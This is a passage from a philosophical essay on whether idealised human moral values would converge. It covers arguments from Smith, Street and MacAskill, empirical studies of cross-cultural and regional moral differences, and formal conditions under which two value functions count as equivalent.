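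Smith required a rational person's desires to be suitably general as well as coherent, which might exclude some odd preferences. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences seem to lack generality. But the requirement can't exclude a desire that other people suffer while allowing a desire that they flourish, because the two are equally general.

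The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that even a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays could be coherent. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), her paper on such "ideally coherent eccentrics", distinguishes two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation without anaesthetic. His earlier and later selves are effectively at war, as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point. In the other, he does not mind the agony even while it lasts. Both versions are very strange, but it is hard to find a step where he reasons badly.

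Street is a *Humean constructivist*. She holds that what a person has reason to do follows from her own values and the facts, and that hardly anything follows from the mere fact that she values things. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue instead that anyone who deliberates is committed to some moral requirements. Street's view implies that a Caligula who coherently values torture has reason to torture people. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's blog (2013), part of her reply is to separate moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. We can then call the torture immoral without showing that Caligula has made a mistake in reasoning.

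I think nothing in the ordinary idea of rationality excludes him.

Firth could do so by requiring a normal human psychology, and Campbell by requiring benevolence, but these are further conditions. Still, an imaginary Caligula shows only that some possible mind would end up elsewhere. He is like someone who starts on the far side of 0.5 in the model with two end points, and there may be no humans on that side.

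### Smith's second attempt

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains that agreement among all actual people would not be enough for him. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, and people in another possible world might all have agreed on something else. Sobel had made a similar point, remarking that if actual agreement were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. Smith therefore had to show that every possible rational being would converge, and he now says his 1994 attempt failed.

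Smith illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers all the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say that one of them started from bad premises, we need a test for good premises that doesn't assume we already know who is right. In 1994 Smith blamed failures to converge on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he admits he never managed to define these without presupposing the answers.

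Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, feeds successfully off its host. Agents learn about the world and act to satisfy their desires, and Smith argues that the best agents do what they have most reason to do across a wide range of circumstances. An agent's later self may want something different and undo his plans, or other people may get in his way. These problems would be less common if all agents wanted everyone to have the capacity to learn and act, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of it. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires. He now lets all their other desires vary, because people need that freedom to choose how to live.

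This would exclude Caligula, but the inference from what all agents need from one another to what each agent must want is too quick. Caligula's plans are safer if other people do not want to interfere with him, but his own wish not to interfere with them does little to protect him. Smith stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but a Caligula with a loyal army may not care whether he counts as ideal. Enoch objects similarly to such theories by asking why anyone should mind being a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent but without the commitments that supposedly come with agency.

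Smith concedes that his argument leaves the content and weight of the desires to help and not to interfere extremely vague, and he expects people to need social rules to make them definite. Even if he is right, two cultures could agree that they should help and not interfere but still disagree about whether arranging a daughter's marriage is interference.

### Random walks and free parameters

Humans might still converge because of what they have in common. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt this in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They accept that people with very different outlooks agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support vaccination. Given enough power over how people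 live, the first might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

They also note that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of moral views. Two people who set out from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

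This picture is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but a weaker argument that people will diverge, because it assumes that the walkers choose their directions more or less independently. People who reflect hear many of the same arguments and answer one another's objections, which is one reason Yudkowsky had them grow up further together. As we saw in the toy model, a pull towards a common point can stop random nudges from accumulating.

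Their argument from *free parameters* is harder to answer. These are the settings that a moral view needs but that facts and consistency do not fix. Suppose two people both end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. They still have to decide what pleasure is and which experiences are best, including experiences that no human has ever had. If there are no moral facts, nothing about the experiences settles these questions. People with other theories have to decide which goods matter besides welfare, how to trade them off, and exactly how quickly extra amounts of a good lose value. The idealisation has settings too, as Oona's choices showed. Superintelligent advisers could correct everyone's factual errors without making them choose the same settings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people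 to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

They think that if there are moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but not necessarily with the motivation to act on them. The truth might be so alien that people would avoid learning it, or would learn it and carry on as before. In that case, everyone could agree about what is right while their value functions, meaning what they would choose, still differed greatly.

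The argument from free parameters also depends on a demanding standard of agreement. The Forethought essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so that a small difference in values can lose almost all of the value a future could have had. Two utilitarians who disagree about which kind of bliss is best fail to converge by that standard, but most people would still say they have the same morality.

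*CEV*, an online post about Yudkowsky's proposal, reaches a similar conclusion from more familiar cases. If we know that someone is a Marxist, a libertarian or a fundamentalist Christian, we can infer little about whether he is rude to waiters, but a great deal about how he would redesign the universe if he could. The post therefore suggests that the further we extrapolate people's values, the less they will agree, and that it would be better to combine their present values before extrapolating. However, the ideologies in this example have not been idealised. The fundamentalist's plans depend on beliefs about God, and the Marxist's on beliefs about history, and full information would confirm or refute many of these beliefs.

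### The case for wider convergence

According to the more optimistic *convergent morality thesis*, the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would roughly coincide. The thesis does not assume that there are moral facts. One defender gives it a probability of about 75 per cent, but warns that the number is not robust.

The main evidence that reflection is not aimless is what it seems to be like. People often reach conclusions by arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and they are more likely to move towards the views of someone who has thought longer about a question than that person is to move towards theirs. But conformity could explain part of this, and most of the thinkers people learn from belong to their own culture or to one that influenced it.

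Some moral rules might also appear wherever minds live together. A society that ultimately values only paperclips and one that ultimately values only staples would probably both prohibit theft, because theft reduces how much a society produces of anything. However long they reflected, they could have the same property law and still disagree about whether to make the same steel into paperclips or staples.

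Human morality may be like this, with one part that any society would derive and another that is peculiar to us. The same defender puts a 40 per cent chance on individual humans ending up with significantly different values, 15 per cent on many humans converging with each other but not with other kinds of mind, and 45 per cent on wider convergence. The overall figure of 75 per cent is higher than this 45, apparently because it also covers minds that reach a common aim by bargaining, a form of moral trade.

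Human-only convergence gets the lowest figure because it requires human minds to be specially close to one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider it less plausible than the alternatives, because they think shared human preferences are too imprecise to make people converge. They think that if humans do converge, something about the world is probably leading other minds to the same values too.

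The middle possibility seems more likely than either argument implies. Humans share a nervous system, a long childhood and a dependence on one another, so it would not be surprising if they all started on the same side of 0.5. The worry about precision is more serious, but it matters less if we are asking whether people would end up with roughly the same morality than if they have to agree on the best possible use of a galaxy.

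### Does convergence make two moralities the same?

If two people end up with the same value function, they may have had the same morality all along, or reflection may have given them one. We can't tell which from the final agreement alone. Suppose a drug in the water supply makes everyone's weight for strangers end at 0.6. We can't infer anything from that agreement about the values people had before they took the drug. The same is true of any procedure that leads from every possible starting point to the same end point, even if it consists of excellent arguments. In the model with two end points, however, if two people end at 0, we can infer that both began below 0.5.

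Some theories define a person's morality as what she would value after idealisation. By that definition, a slaveholder who would become an abolitionist on full reflection already has the same morality as the abolitionists he is fighting. This is a strange way to describe the codes they actually live by. It would be more natural to say that their moralities differ, and that the slaveholder's is mistaken by standards he is already committed to.

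Smith once thought that without convergence, two people who argue about reasons may not be talking about the same thing. Sobel replies that they can both be talking about a third person's reasons. On a Humean view, whether Mary has a reason to emigrate depends on what she would want after proper deliberation, and her friends can be right or wrong about that whatever they want themselves. So people can have a shared subject without convergence. Convergence doesn't guarantee a shared subject either, since two diners can both come to love olives without having one.

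The reason people converge matters. Two surveyors who separately get the same height for a mountain agree because of its actual height, so we can infer that they were measuring the same thing. If the slaveholder and the abolitionist would agree because both were responding to the same considerations, and each could have shown the other where he had gone wrong, they were probably trying to answer the same question from the start. If they would agree only because each happened to grow fond of the same way of life, their values would have become the same only then, and either could later change his mind without being mistaken.

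## Evidence on whether human values converge

Nobody has ever had all the facts or finished reflecting, so no study can observe anyone's idealised values. But researchers have learned a good deal about the values people start with, and something about how those values change over a weekend, a career or a few decades.

### What societies already share

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating (which includes revenge), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs about the ethics and norms of 60 societies around the world from ethnographers' writings, and looked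 for signs that a society regarded any of the seven as morally good or bad. Of the 962 signs, 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired people who stole openly, because it showed that the thieves weren't intimidated. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

So there is no sign that any of the 60 societies reversed these values, but the evidence that they all hold all seven is weaker. The paragraphs about a society attested 4.4 of the values on average. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies, but fair division of disputed resources in only 9. Some of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down, since societies with more paragraphs also showed more of the values. A computer program that later searched the same archive for moral vocabulary also found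 most of the seven in most societies.

Curry and colleagues used a broad standard for what counted as approval. A mention of "family loyalty" was enough, though loyalty is hard to describe without implying approval. Going to war to defend one's group counted as helping it, and a rule against theft counted even if it protected only fellow members. Two clans that steal each other's cattle, forbid theft at home and honour the men who die defending the herd would therefore agree on every item, even though each wants the other's cattle for itself.

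The study also recorded only whether a society approved of something, not how much. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before group and others group before family, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to solidarity in others. This looks like Wong's picture of moralities that share values but rank them differently, and it leaves open whether reflection would make the rankings converge.

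In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what could count as evidence against the theory. He mentions utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. The utilitarians presumably grew up with the usual feelings about family and then argued themselves out of giving those feelings moral weight. If reflection can change a value this common, people who share values now may not share them after idealisation.

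### Differences that facts might not remove

Richard Brandt, whose theory of rational desire we met earlier, did fieldwork among the Hopi people of the American Southwest and described their ethics in a 1954 book. He looked for moral differences between the Hopi and white Americans that no difference in factual belief could explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* retells his best case. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and one informant said nobody objected. Brandt checked whether his informants thought that animals feel no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded after death. He found no such beliefs, and concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

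This is better evidence than most ethnography offers, because Brandt asked whether the moral difference came from disagreement about the facts. But it doesn't meet the test he later proposed, cognitive psychotherapy. A Hopi parent may have known that the bird was in pain without ever dwelling on it. The same goes for a visitor who was shocked by the string and ate chicken that evening. Brandt showed that a moral difference can survive agreement about the facts, but we can't tell from his interviews whether it would survive prolonged attention to those facts.

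The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that the two sides are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if interviews and observation are so unreliable, they can't support the case for convergence either. That seems right, and her objection would also count against the 961 favourable signs in the 60 societies.

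In 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that differences of this kind exist even within one country. They relied on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who held that white southerners in the United States had inherited a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose standing. On Nisbett and Cohen's account, the South's early settlers were herders from the fringes of Britain, where animals were easy to steal and the authorities were far away, so a reputation for toughness protected a man's livelihood.

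In one of their studies, employers across the country received a letter from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old man with one conviction. In some letters he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In others he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike.

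Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues studied the question experimentally in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*. Their first experiment used 83 white male students at the University of Michigan, about half of them from the South. Some of the students walked down a corridor where a man working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped into them and swore at them. Observers who didn't know where the students came from judged 85 per cent of the insulted southerners to be at least as angry as amused, compared with 35 per cent of the insulted northerners. The students then finished a story in which a man sees an acquaintance try to kiss his fiancée. Among southerners, 75 per cent of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20 per cent of those who had not. For northerners the figures were 41 and 55 per cent, a difference that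 could easily be chance.

The southerners whom nobody had insulted wrote the most peaceful endings. This fits the view that southerners differ from northerners over what an insult calls for and not over violence in general. In a second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers used saliva samples to measure cortisol, a stress hormone. It rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 42 per cent in other southerners, compared with 33 per cent in insulted northerners and 39 per cent in other northerners. The researchers had also expected an insult in front of witnesses to have more effect than a private one, but it did not, which is hard to explain if the students were worried about their reputations.

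Doris and Plakias took this research as a counterexample to the view that moral disagreement would mostly disappear under ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult, neither group seems irrational, and southern employers had nothing to gain from being kind to a stranger from Michigan.

A rise in cortisol does not show what a man thinks is right, however, since he can lose his temper and still believe that he ought to walk away. The letters come closer to measuring moral judgment, but Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether even they show a disagreement about what is permissible. The southern employers may have thought the killing wrong but been more willing to forgive it. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, reports both doubts, along with another study that Doris and Plakias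 used. Chinese and American students read about a town where the authorities framed an innocent man for a murder because deadly ethnic riots would break out unless somebody was punished at once. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong. The Chinese students tended to say that it was right, and that the townspeople were responsible for the innocent man's punishment. The groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether he would suffer. Fitzpatrick points out that by blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students showed that they minded what happened to him. Both groups seem to have cared about individual liberty and peace but weighed them differently.

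Fraser and Hauser preferred an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas. Rural Maya there judged a harmful act no worse than a failure to act that did the same harm, while Maya in a nearby town and Western internet users judged the act substantially worse. In a later comparison of eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, whether a person had meant to do harm strongly affected people's judgments in some places and had little or no effect in others. These findings are harder to explain by differences in temper or leniency, because they concern what people think is relevant to blame. It isn't obvious what further fact would change anyone's mind.

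Circumstances might explain some of the differences instead. A northerner might agree that a herder with no sheriff within fifty miles has to answer threats with force. They would then share a principle but apply it to different conditions. Broader evidence suggests that values follow ways of making a living. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups with more trade and money had tales that gave more prominence to trust, helping others and moral values that apply to everyone. But knowing how people came by a value does not tell us whether they would give it up when conditions change. Herding has all but disappeared from the South, and the southern students in Michigan, most of them from well-off families, lived among the same police and classmates as the northerners.

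*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the herding explanation and describes honour as a system of norms for regulating contests over prestige. This makes honour cultures more different from liberal ones than Nisbett and Cohen supposed. It nevertheless argues that honour's principles are plausible in some settings, and concludes that there is more than one sound set of moral values. If that is correct, a fully informed northerner and a fully informed southerner might each come to see the appeal of the other's values, yet never agree on whether honour or restraint should take priority in a bar dispute.

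Fitzpatrick himself replies that the people in these studies had hardly reflected at all. He adopts a psychological model on which people absorb norms from those around them and judge particular cases by fast, mostly unconscious intuition. For instance, many people condemn sex between consenting adult siblings but can't give a principle that explains why. If most moral judgment works like this, few people have put their convictions through anything like reflective equilibrium, so cultures will differ even if careful reflection would bring them together. This considerably weakens the case against convergence, but it gives no positive reason to expect convergence, since people who had all reflected carefully might still differ just as much.

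### Four decades of survey answers

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults in many countries since 1981, and for a long time its results seemed to favour convergence. Forethought summarises the older view that industrialisation moves a society from traditional to secular values, and that the later shift to a knowledge economy moves it from concern with survival to *self-expression*, meaning values such as personal autonomy and tolerance. On this view, countries' values should have become more alike as more of them grew rich.

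National values have grown further apart. The survey included 40 questions about values in all seven of its rounds up to 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total. On 27 of the 40 questions, national averages became more spread out over time. The spread increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis chose it. Within regions, however, neighbouring countries have become more alike.

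The result also holds among countries that took part repeatedly, so changes in which countries took part do not explain it. But most of the widening happened in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

Two societies may be heading towards the same values even while the gap between them grows, because one may be changing faster than the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30, although both populations moved in the same direction. Australia and Pakistan, by contrast, moved in opposite directions on obedience.

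A shrinking gap would not have shown that reflection leads people to agree, either. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which regarded polygamy as a defining practice until the United States government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Sobel warned Smith not to count this sort of agreement. Likewise, some governments may encourage values that set their people apart from the West, but their success would be little evidence of what those people would value after full reflection.

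The surveys do undermine the idea that prosperity and contact are enough to make values converge. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per person in both 2000 and 2020, yet opinions about homosexuality in the two places moved further apart.

### Long and short reflection

Leiter takes disagreements among philosophers to be the most telling evidence against convergence, because reflecting on morality is their profession. They know one another's arguments, so their disagreements are hard to explain by lack of time or training. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32 per cent towards deontology (duties), and 31 per cent towards consequentialism (results). Philosophers have argued about these theories for several generations without a majority coming to favour any of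 them.

This is evidence that careful reasoning leaves room for more than one moral theory, but it measures agreement about theories, and people with different theories can still agree about what to do. A deontologist and a consequentialist will both return a lost wallet, for example. Academia also rewards people for defending distinctive positions. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he argued that people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time, and that it is reasonable to hope for the sort of agreement that the sciences reached once they had the same freedom.

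Philosophers' present opinions may also differ from those they would reach on further reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Most people find it more acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person, than to push a man into its path. Those who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the two cases more alike. This order effect was about as large among the philosophers as among other academics. Making the philosophers pause to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce it. Those who said they had expertise on the problem, or had already held a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible.

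This result counts against convergence because it shows that what happened to Oona and her twin can happen to real philosophers. But an opinion that changes with the order of two paragraphs has not survived idealisation, so the philosophers' disagreements may be less settled than they look. An effect on questionnaire answers is also very different from an effect on somebody's lifelong values, which thousands of conversations have shaped in no particular order.

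Brief group deliberation has sometimes brought people's views closer together. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room gathered more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. Democrats and Republicans started far apart on many of the proposals and finished markedly closer on average. The organisers compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating.

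Some of this movement is what we would expect if the two sides had held different factual beliefs, since people's opinions about a visa scheme depend heavily on what they think it would do. Some of it may have come from politeness, or from liking the other people at the table. The weekend is some evidence that partisans' opinions can move towards each other. It is much weaker evidence about what they would care about once they agreed on all the facts, and the voters were citizens of one country who already shared a political vocabulary.

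### From observed values to idealised ones

The evidence favours partial convergence. Humans seem to start out caring about much the same things, and some of their disagreements shrink when they share information. Differences over how much each thing matters, and whom it applies to, look more durable. For example, the students who read about the framed man agreed on the facts, and apparently on what was at stake, but still gave opposite answers.

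It is much harder to say how far such differences would survive idealisation, and larger samples would not settle it. The stockbroker's problem returns here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers have no agreed list of the influences that count as errors. Emotion might be one of them. If a southerner's anger at an insult distorts his judgment, idealisation should remove it, and he may end up agreeing with the northerner. But the anger may instead be how he recognises that someone has wronged him, in which case the amused northerner may be missing something. The saliva samples don't show which account is right. So Davis, who believes that some disagreements would outlast all correction, treats the persistence of actual disputes as evidence for his view and not as proof.

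Researchers could improve on existing studies by recruiting people from two distant cultures, giving them the same facts and arguments in varied orders over several years, and seeing whether their values moved closer together. If the groups converged, the researchers would have to rule out that one had simply given way to the other, as the Mormons did in 1890. If they stayed apart, a defender of convergence could reply that several years was not long enough.

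## When two value functions give the same verdicts

The two groups in such a study could answer every question the same way and still hold different values, because the researchers might not have asked about the choices on which the groups differ. Formal equivalence is stricter, since it requires two value functions to recommend the same choice in every possible situation. Whether two functions are equivalent therefore depends on what we count as a situation.

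### From the same ranking to the same choices

Ten miners are trapped underground. Two rescue captains agree that getting all ten out is best, getting five out is worse, and getting nobody out is worst. From worst to best, one captain scores these outcomes (0, 6, 10) and the other scores them (0, 3, 10). Their value functions are *ordinally equivalent*, meaning they rank the outcomes in the same order. Whenever the captains know what each plan would achieve, they will choose the same plan.

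Now suppose the captains can either get five miners out for certain or try a route that has a 50 per cent chance of saving all ten and a 50 per cent chance of saving none. Assume that each captain wants the highest expected value, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. The gamble is worth 5 to both. The first captain scores the certain rescue at 6, so she prefers it, while the second scores it at only 3, so he prefers the gamble. Asking them only to rank the outcomes would not have revealed this difference, because they rank them in the same order.

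A judge who knew how every gamble would turn out could ignore this difference, so ordinal equivalence may be enough for Firth's omniscient observer. But people who try to live by the captains' values won't have that knowledge, and they will act differently depending on whose values they adopt.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what two people must share to agree about gambles as well. Suppose someone's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, such as that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. We can then describe her as maximising the expected value of some set of numbers. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), those numbers are unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, but any other change would alter some of her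 choices.

For example, if we double the first captain's scores and add 3, (0, 6, 10) becomes (3, 15, 23). The gamble is now worth 13 and the certain rescue 15, so she still prefers the certain rescue. Her preference always survives this kind of change because it doesn't affect how likely the full rescue must be before she is willing to risk it. If that probability is *p*, then 10*p* = 6 on the old scale and 3 + 20*p* = 15 on the new one, so *p* is 0.6 on both. For the second captain *p* is 0.3, so no multiplying or adding can turn one captain's scores into the other's.

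Two value functions can agree about a huge range of choices, including gambles, without being formally equivalent. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians rank them by the mean. While the number of people stays fixed, the mean is just the sum divided by a constant, so the two views recommend the same choices. But MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total happiness would double, so total utilitarians would favour the policy and average utilitarians would oppose it. Two people who had never considered population policy could have agreed about everything they ever discussed while holding different value functions.

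Some moralities do not fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. An absolutist who would not lie to save any number of lives can't give lying an ordinary score, because enough lives would outweigh it. MacAskill and colleagues suggest scoring each option with a pair of numbers, with the second number mattering only if the first numbers tie. We can still ask whether two absolutists would always choose alike, but we can't find out by looking for an affine transformation between two lists of single numbers.

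### When everything matters twice as much

By this test, a woman for whom everything came to matter twice as much would have the same values as before. MacAskill and colleagues think her values might have changed. They call one theory an *amplified* version of another if it is an affine transformation of the other with larger differences in value between options, and they argue that the two are distinct theories.

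In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie believes that everybody's welfare matters, but that her friends' and family's welfare matters more because of her relationships with them. Suppose she counts a friend's welfare at 2 and a stranger's at 1. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that relationships add nothing, so that everybody counts at 1, which MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might decide that she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so that everybody counts at 2, which they call kinship utilitarianism. She would make exactly the same choices whichever view she was certain of.

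The difference can affect what she should do if she is uncertain which moral theory is right. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a probability of 20 per cent and a rival theory, on which keeping promises usually matters more than doing good, 80 per cent. She could help some strangers by breaking a promise. Breaking it is better by 3 units according to Benthamite utilitarianism, and worse by 1 unit according to the rival theory. If she weights each theory's stakes by its probability, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend when the stakes are comparable, she gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for breaking the promise and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for keeping it, so she should keep it. Kinship utilitarianism doubles the first stake to 6, which gives 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for breaking the promise, so she should break it.

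A sceptic can object that this calculation makes no sense. If a theory is only a ranking of gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and there is no fact about whether a unit of utilitarian value is larger or smaller than a unit of the rival's. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a theory also includes an account of why things matter. A kinship utilitarian has two reasons to save a stranger, his welfare and her relationship to him, while a Benthamite has only the first. Different feelings may also be appropriate under different theories. In another of their examples, Ursula used to think that killing was ten times as bad as letting someone die, and now thinks they are equally bad. She may be horrified by her own past if she has decided that letting people die is worse than she thought, or blame killers less if she has decided that killing is less bad.

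One way to avoid the question is to rescale every theory so that its best and worst options are the same distance apart, but this has strange results. Suppose the options are a world with no sentient creatures, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. A utilitarian who counts only humans scores them 0, 100 and 100. One who counts each animal as half a human scores them 0, 100 and 500. Rescaling the second set of scores to run from 0 to 100 lowers the score of the world with 100 humans to 20. So anyone who started to care about animals would have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

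This is a good reason to think we can sometimes compare stakes across theories, but it doesn't follow that Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism are different guides to conduct. Doubling one theory's stakes changed her decision only because the other theory's stakes stayed the same. If we double both, breaking the promise gets 1.2 and keeping it gets 1.6, so she keeps it. MacAskill and colleagues accept that two people could differ only in that one holds amplified versions of all the other's theories, a difference that would not show in anything either of them chose.

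Sophie's uncertainty may also disappear as her values are idealised, and then the form she held would make no difference to her own choices. It could still matter to anyone combining her values with other people's. Yudkowsky's procedure gives more weight to people who care more strongly, so a machine following it would have to determine whether a kinship utilitarian cares twice as much as a Benthamite, and it could not do so from the choices each would make alone.

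### The same rule and different preferred worlds

Many value functions take account of who is choosing. An ethical egoist believes that each person should bring about the outcome that is best for herself. Ann and Beth, the diners who each wanted the bigger slice of cake, could both be egoists, and we can write their shared rule as a function *V*(*w*, *i*), which scores a world *w* by how good it is for a person *i*. If *w*₁ is the world in which Ann gets the bigger slice and *w*₂ is the one in which Beth does, then

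*V*(*w*₁, Ann) > *V*(*w*₂, Ann), but *V*(*w*₂, Beth) > *V*(*w*₁, Beth).

Two agents can have the same value function but prefer different worlds. Philosophers call this kind of value *agent-relative*. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) compares it to a race in which two runners both want to win but only one can.

Two people can also prefer the same outcome but have different value functions. Suppose Carol is devoted to Ann and thinks everyone should do whatever is best for Ann. Carol and Ann both prefer *w*₁, and they will never quarrel as long as only Ann's interests are at stake. But under Ann's rule, Carol should take the bigger slice for herself, so their value functions differ.

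People who are not egoists can also have agent-relative values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Most people think Abe should keep his promise, even though two broken promises are worse than one. If Bert were in Abe's position, the same people would tell Bert to keep his. So people who share this view about promises can want different things to happen, just as egoists can.

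We have been comparing moralities by their verdicts in the same circumstances, and it seems natural to count being Abe, or being Ann, as one of the circumstances. If Ann and Beth swapped places, each would do what the other had done, so they have the same morality. They would still fight over the cake even if they knew all the facts, whereas two equally informed total utilitarians would have nothing to fight about. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that the distinction between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories is more important than the one between consequentialist theories and the rest. He seems to be right, at least for anyone who hopes that a shared morality would bring peace.

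Brown doubts that people with agent-relative values are all maximising a single thing. Nobody has to choose between a world in which she is Ann and one in which she is Beth, so their choices don't show how Ann's scores compare with Beth's. We could double all of Ann's scores and leave Beth's alone, and neither woman would act differently. Brown concludes that it is better to describe such theories as giving each person something different to maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees with him about whether a theory that uses only agent-neutral value can include agent-centred constraints like Abe's. Whoever is right, we can still compare two agent-relative moralities by putting the same person in the same position and checking whether both give the same verdict on what she should do.

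### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two people might agree about what everybody should do in every situation but disagree about why. Philosophers have a technique for constructing theories that match in this way, called *consequentializing*. It turns a theory that does not judge acts by their outcomes into one that does, while keeping the same verdicts. As Dreier described it in 1993, we take whatever features of an act the original theory treats as relevant and count them among the act's consequences.

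For example, suppose someone thinks that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wants us to obey the Ten Commandments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to build a counterpart to her theory. We rank any outcome in which the agent obeys the commandments above any outcome in which she breaks one, and tell her to bring about the highest-ranked outcome she can. On both theories, she must not lie or commit murder. But on the first theory lying is wrong because God forbids it, and on the second it is wrong because a better outcome was available. *Going Algorithmic* quotes Douglas Portmore, who thinks that any "remotely plausible" theory has a counterpart like this.

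Brown shows that some theories have no counterpart that gives the same verdicts and requires people to maximise a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose a utilitarian thinks an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as the best available. If her options are worth 100, 80 and 120, she needs at least 96, so the option worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, she needs only 80, so both are permissible. No single ranking can reproduce these verdicts, because the first choice requires the 100 to rank above the 80, and a maximiser could then never permissibly choose the 80 when the 100 was available.

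Brown also argues that the recipe fails for theories with genuine moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because a finite set of ranked options always has at least one at the top. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, so that each option has another ranked above it, but it is hard to see what it could mean for outcome A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that the recipe fails even for standard versions of Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

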